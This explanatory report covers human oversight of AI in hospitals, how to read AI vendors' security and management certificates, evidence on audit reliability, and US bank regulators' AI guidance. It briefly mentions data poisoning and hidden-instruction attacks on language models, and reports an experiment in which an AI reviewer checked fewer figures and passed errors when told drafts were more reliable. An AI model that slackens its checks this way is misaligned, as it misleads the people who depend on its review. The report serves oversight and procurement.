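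Human review worked well in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). After AI help, accuracy improved more often than it fell. It fell in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Harm was rare partly because the AI made few errors that could mislead the pathologists.

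It may not matter much whether doctors consult the AI before or after forming their own view. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. But doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone, so a hospital cannot assume that adding a reviewer improves every system and has to measure the effect.

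Training alone does not stop AI errors from misleading human reviewers. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did so. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones.

A confidence display helped physicians in another trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. They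 scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. A hospital could ask its vendor for a similar display, but a green light on a wrong answer might do the same damage as a misleading citation.

Some of these experiments contained far more errors than doctors on a ward are likely to see. Half the recommendations in the confidence trial were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 later suggestions in the mammography study. The pathology trial's error rate was 2.3%, close to the 2% assumed for the visit notes. At the example hospital, a doctor who signs ten notes a day would see a serious error about once a week. Doctors may find it harder to stay alert for errors this rare, and if so, the 60% catch rate is too high.

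The researchers also varied only the AI's advice or how it appeared, not how much time the doctors had. Time could matter too. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an earlier synthesis that explains automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. If that is right, a doctor with a full waiting room would check less. Lijo found a related effect in an experiment where an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures each. When he told the reviewer that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People might behave differently, but a hospital that tells its doctors a tool is "99% accurate" should expect some of them to check less.

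### What reviewers need

Having a person sign off on every output achieves little if that person cannot find errors or act on them. *From model failure to system harm* lists the conditions for real oversight as knowledge, room to think, authority to decide and a genuine opportunity to intervene.

The hospital should put review time in doctors' schedules before it counts any savings from AI drafting, because managers may be tempted to cut that time if drafting saves less than they hoped. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports on a New York University study in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient, so another minute of checking would turn the saving into a loss. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and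 their doctors, using a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. According to Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the Dartmouth researchers found that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. Doctors may be sending drafts that they would have worded differently, since the New York study measured response times while the Dartmouth tool measured how far drafts were from what doctors would write.

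Reviewers also need information that did not come from the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong support pushed accuracy below what people achieved without help. A doctor checking a visit note can compare it with their own memory of the visit, but that memory fades, so doctors should sign notes the same day.

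The example hospital's billing clerk is less able to catch errors than the doctor. The clerk compares each suggested code with the visit note, which an AI system also drafted. If the note records an examination that never happened, the code for that examination will match the note and the clerk will approve a false claim. The clerk can catch a code that does not fit the note, but only the doctor can catch an error in the note itself, so the hospital should not count their reviews as two checks on the same error.

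Reviewers' authority depends partly on small details. If clerks have to write a reason to reject a code but can accept one with a click, busy clerks will accept more of them. The hospital can instead require reasons for a sample of both rejections and acceptances. Staff also need to know that they may stop a system without waiting for a manager, particularly at night, and that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

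### The Purolea case

Human review can fail when nobody has the knowledge to do it, as at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected it in October 2025. In a warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the agency wrote that the company had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records to comply with federal rules. The company had not adequately reviewed these documents, which the FDA treated as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the rules on a drug maker's quality control unit.

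The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. A reviewer who knew the rules only from the agent's documents could not have noticed the omission, but someone trained in drug manufacturing would have known to look for validation.

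Purolea had many problems besides its use of AI. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened from the manufacturing area to the outside. The company had released products without testing them for microbes and had not adequately tested its ingredients. It also relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The letter doesn't establish how much harm the AI documents did, because a company in this condition would probably have failed an inspection without them.

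FDA's warning letter to Purolea does not forbid drug makers to use AI. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the attorney Kalie Richardson, who thought that the agency objected to the lack of review and that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong." Purolea had already stopped production, but if it resumes and uses AI for this work, FDA requires an authorised person from its quality unit to review and clear every output or recommendation. A small organisation without such a person would have to hire one, pay an outside expert, or keep AI out of the task.

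### When review replaces testing

If an organisation tests a system less because a person will catch its errors, it needs evidence that the person does. *Annex 22*, a European rule for medicine makers that was still a draft in November 2026, makes this explicit. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, prepared it with the European Commission. Clause 3.3 applies when a model feeds into a person's decision and the company has tested the model less as a result. The company should then describe the person's responsibility in the model's intended use, and monitor the person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of the review. It may need to review or test every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly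 it tested the model.

In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column in Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari interprets the two clauses as letting a company test less if it does more to manage the reviewer. Bhandari thinks managing the reviewer is harder, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

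The visit notes example shows why the reviewer's performance matters. If 2% of the tool's notes contain a serious error and doctors catch 60% of those errors, 0.8% of signed notes still contain one. If the hospital skips its test of the tool and the true error rate is 4%, doctors would have to catch 80% of errors to keep the final rate at 0.8%, and the hospital wouldn't know whether they did.

The hospital could measure this by planting errors in notes from invented visits, which keeps the errors out of real records. Two staff members would prepare 100 draft notes, plant one serious error in each of 50, and give the doctors a recording of each visit to check against. At two minutes per note, the reading would take a little over three hours, which can come out of the 120 hours for the notes' full check. If the doctors catch 30 of the 50 errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence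 interval from about 46% to 72%. They will probably catch a larger share than they do in normal work, because they know it is a test and errors are far more common than usual. The test can still show which errors they miss.

PIC/S also wants companies to know how well people did the job before the model was introduced, because under clause 4.3 the model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. Under clause 9.2, a model might mark a result "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The case would then go to a person, leaving the reviewer more time for difficult ones. This approach works only if the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

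Even a consistent reviewer can miss a pattern that spans many outputs. Bhandari advised a drug maker whose AI tool classified manufacturing problems by risk. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable by itself. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had always rated one site's problems as medium or low risk, although some should have been high. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the site with the low ratings did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and rated problems lower when it did not find them. The company then required a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any site whose data had not been used to train it.

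The example hospital can look for the same kind of fault by grouping its results. If the X-ray tool flags 3% of images from day shifts and almost none from night shifts, a radiologist reading one image at a time is unlikely to notice, but a two-row spreadsheet with the rate for each shift would make the difference obvious.

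## Reading the vendor's certificates and reports

Every full check at the example hospital includes reading the documents the vendor supplies. These can cover how the company manages its AI, how well the product protects data, or how often its outputs are right. Good evidence on one of these subjects is weak evidence on the others.

| Evidence | Who examines | Against what | Time covered | Subject |
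|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 type 1 | An accounting firm | Criteria of the American accountants' institute (AICPA) | One date | Mostly security |
| SOC 2 type 2 | An accounting firm | The same criteria | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months | Mostly security |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | International standard for managing information security | Three years, with yearly audits | Security |
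| HITRUST AI security certification | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | HITRUST's own requirements | One or two years | Security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | International standard for managing AI | Three years, with yearly audits | Management |
| FDA clearance | The FDA, mostly from the maker's data | A similar device already on the market | Until a significant change | Performance in a stated use |
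| Model card and vendor tests | Usually nobody outside the vendor | Whatever the vendor chose | The date of the test | Performance |

### Security: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and HITRUST

SOC 2 is an attestation report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on controls that a company has described. For a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the vendor described its controls fairly and designed them suitably, as of one date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period. For example, if a vendor requires that departing employees lose access within a day, a type 1 auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense. A type 2 auditor also checks, for a sample of people who left, how soon after their last day at work their accounts were closed.

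Every SOC 2 report covers security. The vendor decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", which comes closest to a test of the product. For the sepsis alert, processing integrity might include whether every laboratory result reached the software on time, but it would not include whether the software was right about the patient. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, notes that SOC 2 has no specific requirements for governing AI, although a vendor can ask its auditor to examine AI controls as well. Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that sells these audits.

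A SOC 2 report can also leave out the vendor's own suppliers. The vendor of the visit-note tool might rent its servers from one company and its language model from another, and "carve out" both from the report. The auditor then examines how the vendor supervises those companies, but not their own controls. A hospital that wants to know what happens to a recorded consultation after it reaches the language model needs the model supplier's report too.

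ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a company manages information security, from assessing its risks to correcting its faults. Sigman describes the audit, which follows the same steps as the one for ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor first spends a day or two on policies and documents, then one to three weeks interviewing staff, watching how they work and collecting evidence. Once the vendor has corrected any failings, it gets a certificate that lasts three years. In shorter yearly audits, the auditor checks only a sample of the controls. A full audit then starts the next three-year cycle.

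The customer usually sees only the certificate, which is a page or two long and contains no test results. A SOC 2 type 2 report can be a hundred pages long and lists each test with its outcome. The report is more useful to a hospital that wants to know what went wrong at the vendor.

HITRUST, an American company that sets security requirements for healthcare, introduced a certification for AI security in late 2024. It adds up to 44 AI requirements to one of HITRUST's general security assessments, covering threats such as tampering with training data or hidden instructions that make a language model misbehave. An approved outside firm tests the controls, and HITRUST reviews that work before it issues the certificate. This review is an advantage over SOC 2, but the certification doesn't cover diagnostic accuracy or bias.

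### Management: ISO/IEC 42001, URAC and the Joint Commission

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same kind of audit to how a company manages AI. Its 38 controls cover subjects such as impact assessment, data quality and human oversight. An auditor might check that the vendor of a sepsis alert has a procedure for testing the model and follows it. The vendor could pass with a mediocre model, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy.

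The certificate's value to a customer depends on the role for which the company was certified. Gierl (2026), also a Schellman auditor, explains in *ISO 42001* that a company must state whether it makes AI, provides it to others or uses AI built by someone else. A provider has to manage the risks of the product itself, including bias and poor training data. A user has to manage the risks of its own use, such as staff trusting the output too much. A software company certified only as a user may have excellent rules for its employees' use of chatbots but no audited process for the product it sells.

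A company certified as a provider should have documents that help a customer. Gierl says its duties include telling customers what the AI can do, where its limits are and how to override it. He also reports that providers often cannot produce a written analysis of bias or a record of where their training data came from. The hospital could ask for both, since a certified provider should have them ready.

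In the United States, the Joint Commission offers a voluntary certification for healthcare organisations that use AI, based on its guidance with CHAI. It assesses the organisation in five areas, including governance, data management and monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme does not validate or certify individual tools. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it does not certify appropriate use cases either.

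In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first to earn the certification. If a vendor says Hackensack uses its product, the hospital learns that a network with audited procedures chose it. That is a useful reference, and the hospital could ask Hackensack what its tests found. But the certificate belongs to Hackensack, and the vendor cannot pass it on to other customers.

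URAC, another American healthcare accreditor, offers separate paths for developers and for organisations that use AI, so a vendor may hold its accreditation. URAC states that it does not certify that a system is safe, effective or legally compliant. HIT Consultant reports that the first three accreditations went to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, and that the programme assesses how organisations manage AI in daily work. A hospital should therefore count URAC accreditation as evidence about management, and check which path the vendor took.

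### Performance: clearances, model cards and outside tests

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's clearance process. The maker submits evidence that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA reviews this evidence, generally relying on the maker's tests rather than running its own. It then publishes a summary with the device's approved purpose (its indications for use) and often some test results.

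The hospital should compare the clearance's indications with its own intended-use statement. The X-ray tool's clearance might cover moving adults' frontal X-rays up the queue when they show a possible collapsed lung, which matches the hospital's use. It would not support treating an unflagged image as normal, a use the hospital has already excluded. A clearance has no expiry date, but a significant change to the device generally needs a new one, unless the FDA approved a plan for such changes in advance. The hospital should ask whether the version it runs is the cleared version. The billing, no-show and chatbot systems will have no clearance because they are not medical devices.

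A *model card* is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. It is often the only performance evidence for software that needs no clearance, and the vendor decides what goes in it. A vendor could test a model at ten hospitals and publish the best three results without writing anything false. The hospital should check the number of cases, how the vendor established the right answers, and whether any of the test patients were also in the training data. It should also ask whether the vendor tested the model at any sites that the card leaves out.

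Some headline figures mean little without a short calculation. Suppose the card for the sepsis alert shows that it catches 85% of patients with sepsis and correctly gives no alert for 85% of the rest. A hospital with 2,000 inpatients a year, 40 of whom develop sepsis, would get 34 correct alerts and 294 false ones, so only about one alert in ten would be correct. Nurses might soon stop responding, even if every number on the card is accurate. Local testing is needed to check whether the numbers would hold in a new hospital.

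Outside tests of performance are less common than security audits. The British Standards Institution sells one that examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system works as intended. In the United States, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new joint offer from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A customer would still need to know which tasks and failures the tests covered, because an agent that resists hackers may choose the wrong billing code.

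### Reading a certificate in fifteen minutes

Nobody at the example hospital has time to read a hundred-page audit report in full, but a reader with the purchase contract and the intended-use statement at hand can find the main problems in about fifteen minutes.

| Minutes | What to find | Reason to stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal entity | The name differs from the company on the contract |
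| 2 | Product and version | The AI feature's name is missing, or the feature is newer than the audit |
| 3 | Scope statement | It covers one office, one data centre or the company's own use of AI |
| 2 | Exclusions | The vendor left out the model supplier, the host or the controls that matter most |
| 3 | Exceptions found | A failure affects patient data, or the vendor gives no plan to fix it |
| 1 | Dates | The certificate has expired, or the audit period ended more than a year ago |
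| 1 | Accreditation of the certifier | The accreditation body's register does not list the certifier for this standard |
| 2 | Duties left to the customer | The hospital does not carry them out |

The auditor's opinion comes near the front of a SOC 2 report and names the system and the dates covered. The reader should check whether the opinion is "unqualified", meaning the auditor had no serious reservations. A qualified opinion can still be useful if the problem is in a part of the system the hospital doesn't use. The vendor's description of the system comes next and lists the excluded suppliers, and the test results are towards the back. Searching the file for "exception", "carve-out" and the name of the AI feature saves most of the reading.

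An exception is a test result showing that a control did not work. If two of 25 departed employees kept their access for a week, the hospital should look for the vendor's explanation and ask whether anyone used those accounts. A report without exceptions may come from a very careful vendor or an undemanding auditor, while a few small exceptions at least show that the auditor found and recorded problems.

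For an ISO certificate, the exclusions are in a separate document called the Statement of Applicability. Gierl explains that a company selects from the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and must justify in this document any it leaves out. You can't tell from the certificate alone that a vendor excluded, for example, the data quality controls. If the vendor considers the full statement confidential, it may agree to show it on a video call.

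Accreditation is an outside check on the certifier. According to Sigman, an accreditation body watches the certifier carry out an audit, reviews its methods and the competence of its staff, and repeats the process every year. Certifiers can issue certificates without accreditation. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first certified against ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft of the standard had come out. In Britain, anyone can look up accredited certifiers on CertCheck, a service run by UKAS, the national accreditation body. A SOC 2 auditor must instead be a licensed accounting firm, and the hospital can check the licence with the American state that issued it.

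Readers most often overlook the duties that a SOC 2 report leaves to the customer, called "complementary user entity controls". A vendor may assume that the hospital will close the accounts of its own former employees, require a second login step and tell the vendor about suspected breaches. The auditor's opinion on access depends on those assumptions. If former nurses at the hospital can still log in, a clean report on the vendor gives little protection. Copying these duties into the hospital's list, with a named person responsible for each, may be the most useful part of the exercise.

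### A valid certificate for the wrong product

Suppose the example hospital bought its visit-note tool from an invented company, Alder Records, which also supplies the hospital's record system. Alder says on its website that it is "SOC 2 and ISO 42001 certified". In November 2026, the hospital asks for the documents and receives a SOC 2 type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Alder's SOC 2 report does not cover the visit-note tool. The report defines the system as the "Alder Record Platform", made up of charting, ordering and scheduling, and never mentions the tool by name. A sentence on page 31 excludes products Alder acquired during the report period, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Alder got the tool by buying a smaller company in March, and the tool still runs on that company's servers. The legal entity in the report matches the contract, and a licensed firm signed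 the report. For the products the report does cover, the opinion is unqualified, and the only exception is two late account closures, which Alder has since fixed.

The ISO certificate is also genuine. It comes from an accredited certifier and is valid until 2028. It covers Alder as a user of AI tools in customer support, so the certifier had no reason to look at an AI product that Alder sells to hospitals.

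After fifteen minutes, the hospital has found nothing false in either document, and it has good evidence about the security of its record system. For the visit-note tool, which receives recordings of doctors talking with patients, it has none. The website's wording is wrong about SOC 2, which is an attestation and not a certification, but the more serious problem is that it doesn't say which products the documents cover. The hospital writes "no evidence in scope" beside the tool and sends Alder these questions:

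- Did the company you bought have a security report of its own, and may we see it?
- When will the tool come within the scope of your SOC 2 examination?
- Who supplies the language model, where does it run, and does that supplier keep our recordings?
- Which tests of the tool's accuracy have you run since March?

Alder may have good answers. The smaller company might have a recent SOC 2 report, which the hospital could review in another fifteen minutes without having to look for a new vendor. If Alder only promises to include the tool next year, that is not evidence about the current system.

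### How reliable certificates are

A certificate can cover the right product and still be wrong if the certifier did little work or had a reason to be lenient. The evidence on this is better in other fields than in AI.

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared the seals on more than 500,000 popular sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for dangers to visitors. By SiteAdvisor's ratings, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

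Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A doubtful site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop does, so doubtful sites will be especially keen to have a seal that is easy to get. The later version of the research, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that the difference persisted among more complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better, and Edelman judged it to have some positive value.

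TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, since certification may have improved each site that went through it, while the sites that applied were worse to begin with. SiteAdvisor also rated dangers that a privacy seal was never meant to cover, such as harmful downloads. But an ordinary visitor probably still took the seal as a sign that the site was safe, and hospitals could make the same mistake with a security certificate on an AI vendor's website.

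The way vendors pay auditors may matter even more. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The factories had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, and each normally chose and paid its own. About half kept this arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

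Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. This means that at least 52 of every 93 factories that passed, more than half, were over the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution.

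The trial changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. It also can't provide an error rate for software audits. Accounting firms and certifiers have licences and reputations to lose, and someone reviews their work. But AI vendors, like the factories, usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who disappoints a client may not get next year's contract.

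### What is known about AI audits

Most recent evidence on AI audits concerns the market for them, not their accuracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, but finds the quality of their services unclear. Some assessors hold certificates of competence, but the department found the quality of these certificates hard to judge, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The department also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

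*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a method for outside assessors and a small test of it on real systems, including an allocation tool at a public agency. The assessor uses a chart of who is responsible at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, and a scoring guide that covers both the process and the resulting system. The early results are somewhat encouraging and suggest that the method works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. However, the test did not measure how many problems the assessors missed, which is what a customer most needs to know.

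A more basic problem is that a SOC 2 report may be fabricated. In 2026, a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, of fabricating audit reports for hundreds of clients. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that the group worked from a leaked spreadsheet and claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the accusation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

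Delve denies the claims, which remain allegations. According to IANS Research, the company replied that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the group called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Similar wording is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many honest auditors reuse standard text for standard controls.

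The allegations suggest an easy check. A real report should contain details specific to the vendor, such as system names, sample sizes and test dates. A hospital with reports from several vendors can compare the test results side by side. If the reports on two unrelated companies contain the same odd sentence about staff, someone should call the audit firm, using a number from the firm's own website, and ask whether it issued both reports.

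### The case for certificates

Shared audits save duplicated work, as shared tests do. If each of a vendor's 300 hospital customers did its own two-week audit, the audits would take about 12 working years in total. Few vendors would agree to this, and most small hospitals have no one who could do the audit.

Auditors can also see things that no single customer can. They interview the vendor's engineers and review records of who had access to which data. The department's roadmap lists what an AI assessor may need, including training data, the model's parameters, and records of how the vendor monitors and repairs the system. Many vendors would refuse to show these to a 90-bed hospital. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, argues that internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring independence, specialised skills and a fresh view. It considers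 outside assessment a complement to a company's own safety work, but its members have an interest in keeping that work in-house.

But assessors don't always get this access. The department reports that vendors may withhold information to protect trade secrets, or because they don't know what an assessor needs. Some assessors see the inner workings of a system and others see only documents, so two reports with similar titles can rest on very different evidence. The hospital should find out what each report's assessor was able to see.

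Certification can also make vendors improve. A vendor has to correct its failings before an ISO certifier will issue a certificate, and TRUSTe said the same of its own programme. Pressure on vendors to provide assurance evidence increasingly comes from people with more bargaining power than a small hospital, which benefits without having to negotiate. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British trade association techUK, reports that investors ask for this evidence before they invest and that insurers consider it when they decide on cover.

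The cost of certificates can also keep small vendors from getting them. The department cites a 2021 survey about a security certification that took six months to a year on average and that many firms avoided because of the price. A young company with a good sepsis model and no SOC 2 report may lack the money for one. The hospital should ask it more questions rather than assume it is careless, although reviewing the answers takes staff time.

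### Proposals for better assessments

Many current proposals concern what an assessment should include. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the people affected. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed much of what employers do. The group's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that some assessors need to work without limits on what they examine or how they describe their findings. A vendor that pays for an audit is unlikely to offer such terms.

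Even with better scope, assessment would still be technically difficult. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the same group notes that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and to predict how people will use a system. The British department gave a related reason for not yet certifying assessors' methods. Good practice is still emerging, so a quality mark might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and assessors would find it harder to change a method once it was certified. The department chose to start with assessors' skills and build a profession around them. Meanwhile, UKAS is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

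Other proposals aim to make assessments independent. On 29 September 2026, the White House and large AI companies announced an accord that calls for outside assessment of the companies' safeguards. Desai objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might examine controls it had helped to design, or agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistake limited findings for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which would gain from a rule requiring accredited assessors, but the objection is still valid.

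The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out some of the missing rules. AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them, and payment should not depend on the findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that a longer set of standards from the same forum has serious gaps. In his reading, the standards' employment check misses people who recently worked for the company being evaluated or are waiting for a job offer from it. He also doubts that any such rules can stop evaluators from softening their findings to be invited back.

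The Gujarat trial supports that last concern. Ordinary auditors there had an incentive to please the factory because it would choose next year's auditor, and a ban on payments tied to the findings would have left that incentive in place. To remove it, someone other than the vendor must pick the assessor. A group of hospitals that buy the same product could choose the assessor through their purchasing organisation, set the scope to include the AI features they use, and have the vendor pay a fixed fee into a common fund. The vendor would have to agree, and it is more likely to do so for 50 customers than for one.

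## Finding out what regulators accept from a vendor

Even good vendor evidence may not satisfy an inspector. The evidence inspectors accept varies by sector, and several of the most relevant rules are drafts or have no legal force of their own. An organisation therefore needs to find out which vendor evidence counts, what it must still demonstrate itself, and what can happen if it doesn't.

### Banks in the United States

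The model guidance that American regulators revised in April 2026 has a short section on vendor products. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. They still want a bank to apply the same principles to a bought model as to one it built:

- understand the model's theory, design, development data and performance
- validate it, which means checking that it performs as expected and finding its limits
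- keep comparing its outputs with what actually happened
- document, justify and evaluate any changes made to fit it to the bank

A bank may use an outside reviewer for validation. The regulators care more about how rigorous the review is than about the reviewer's place in the organisation. A small bank could therefore hire a consultant, or share one with other banks, as long as it oversees the work and uses the results. The regulators don't state whether a vendor's own test report would be enough. Such a report could help a bank understand the model, but a vendor's employees would struggle to provide the independent "effective challenge" the regulators also want. A SOC 2 report would contribute very little to any of the four tasks.

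A bank can do some of this work without seeing the code. Suppose a small bank buys a credit scorecard, and the vendor's documents predict that 3% of approved borrowers will default within a year. The bank approves 600 loans and expects 18 defaults, but gets 31. If borrowers default independently of one another, a result that bad would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The bank now has grounds to raise its cutoff or question the vendor, even though it knows nothing about how the scorecard works. (A local recession could also explain the result, because borrowers would then default together.)

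Regulators generally expect validation before a model's first use, but they allow exceptions, for example when a business need is urgent. In those cases, the bank should tell users about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The guidance is not binding, but a footnote preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Regulators could therefore act against a bank if a scorecard it never validated led it to make reckless loans, though not simply because it ignored the guidance.

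A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still need the guidance if it has unusually many or unusually complex models, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), refers to an earlier clarification that community banks don't have to validate their models every year.

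### The gap for generative AI in banks

The regulators left generative AI and agents out of the guidance because the technology is new and changing fast. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves, especially those about agents.

In April, the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations.

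On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", a term that now replaces "artificial intelligence" in some federal documents. The framework applies mostly to generative AI and agents. Examiners are to consider what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, rather than how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

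The framework includes vendor risk under "assurance", alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks when it relies on an outside model or one that changes continuously. The bank may also need to recheck privacy when the model or its provider changes. If a bank's chatbot vendor replaces the underlying model, an examiner could reasonably ask what the bank rechecked.

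This framework creates no duties for banks either. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It is still worth reading for a small bank, because it shows what an examiner may ask. Many small banks answer to a state regulator instead of the OCC. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

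General guidance on outside suppliers also covers AI vendors. On 11 September, four agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance, which they now consider too detailed. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities. The agencies will accept comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 version remains in effect until they finish. Both versions are non-binding.

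### Medicine makers in Europe

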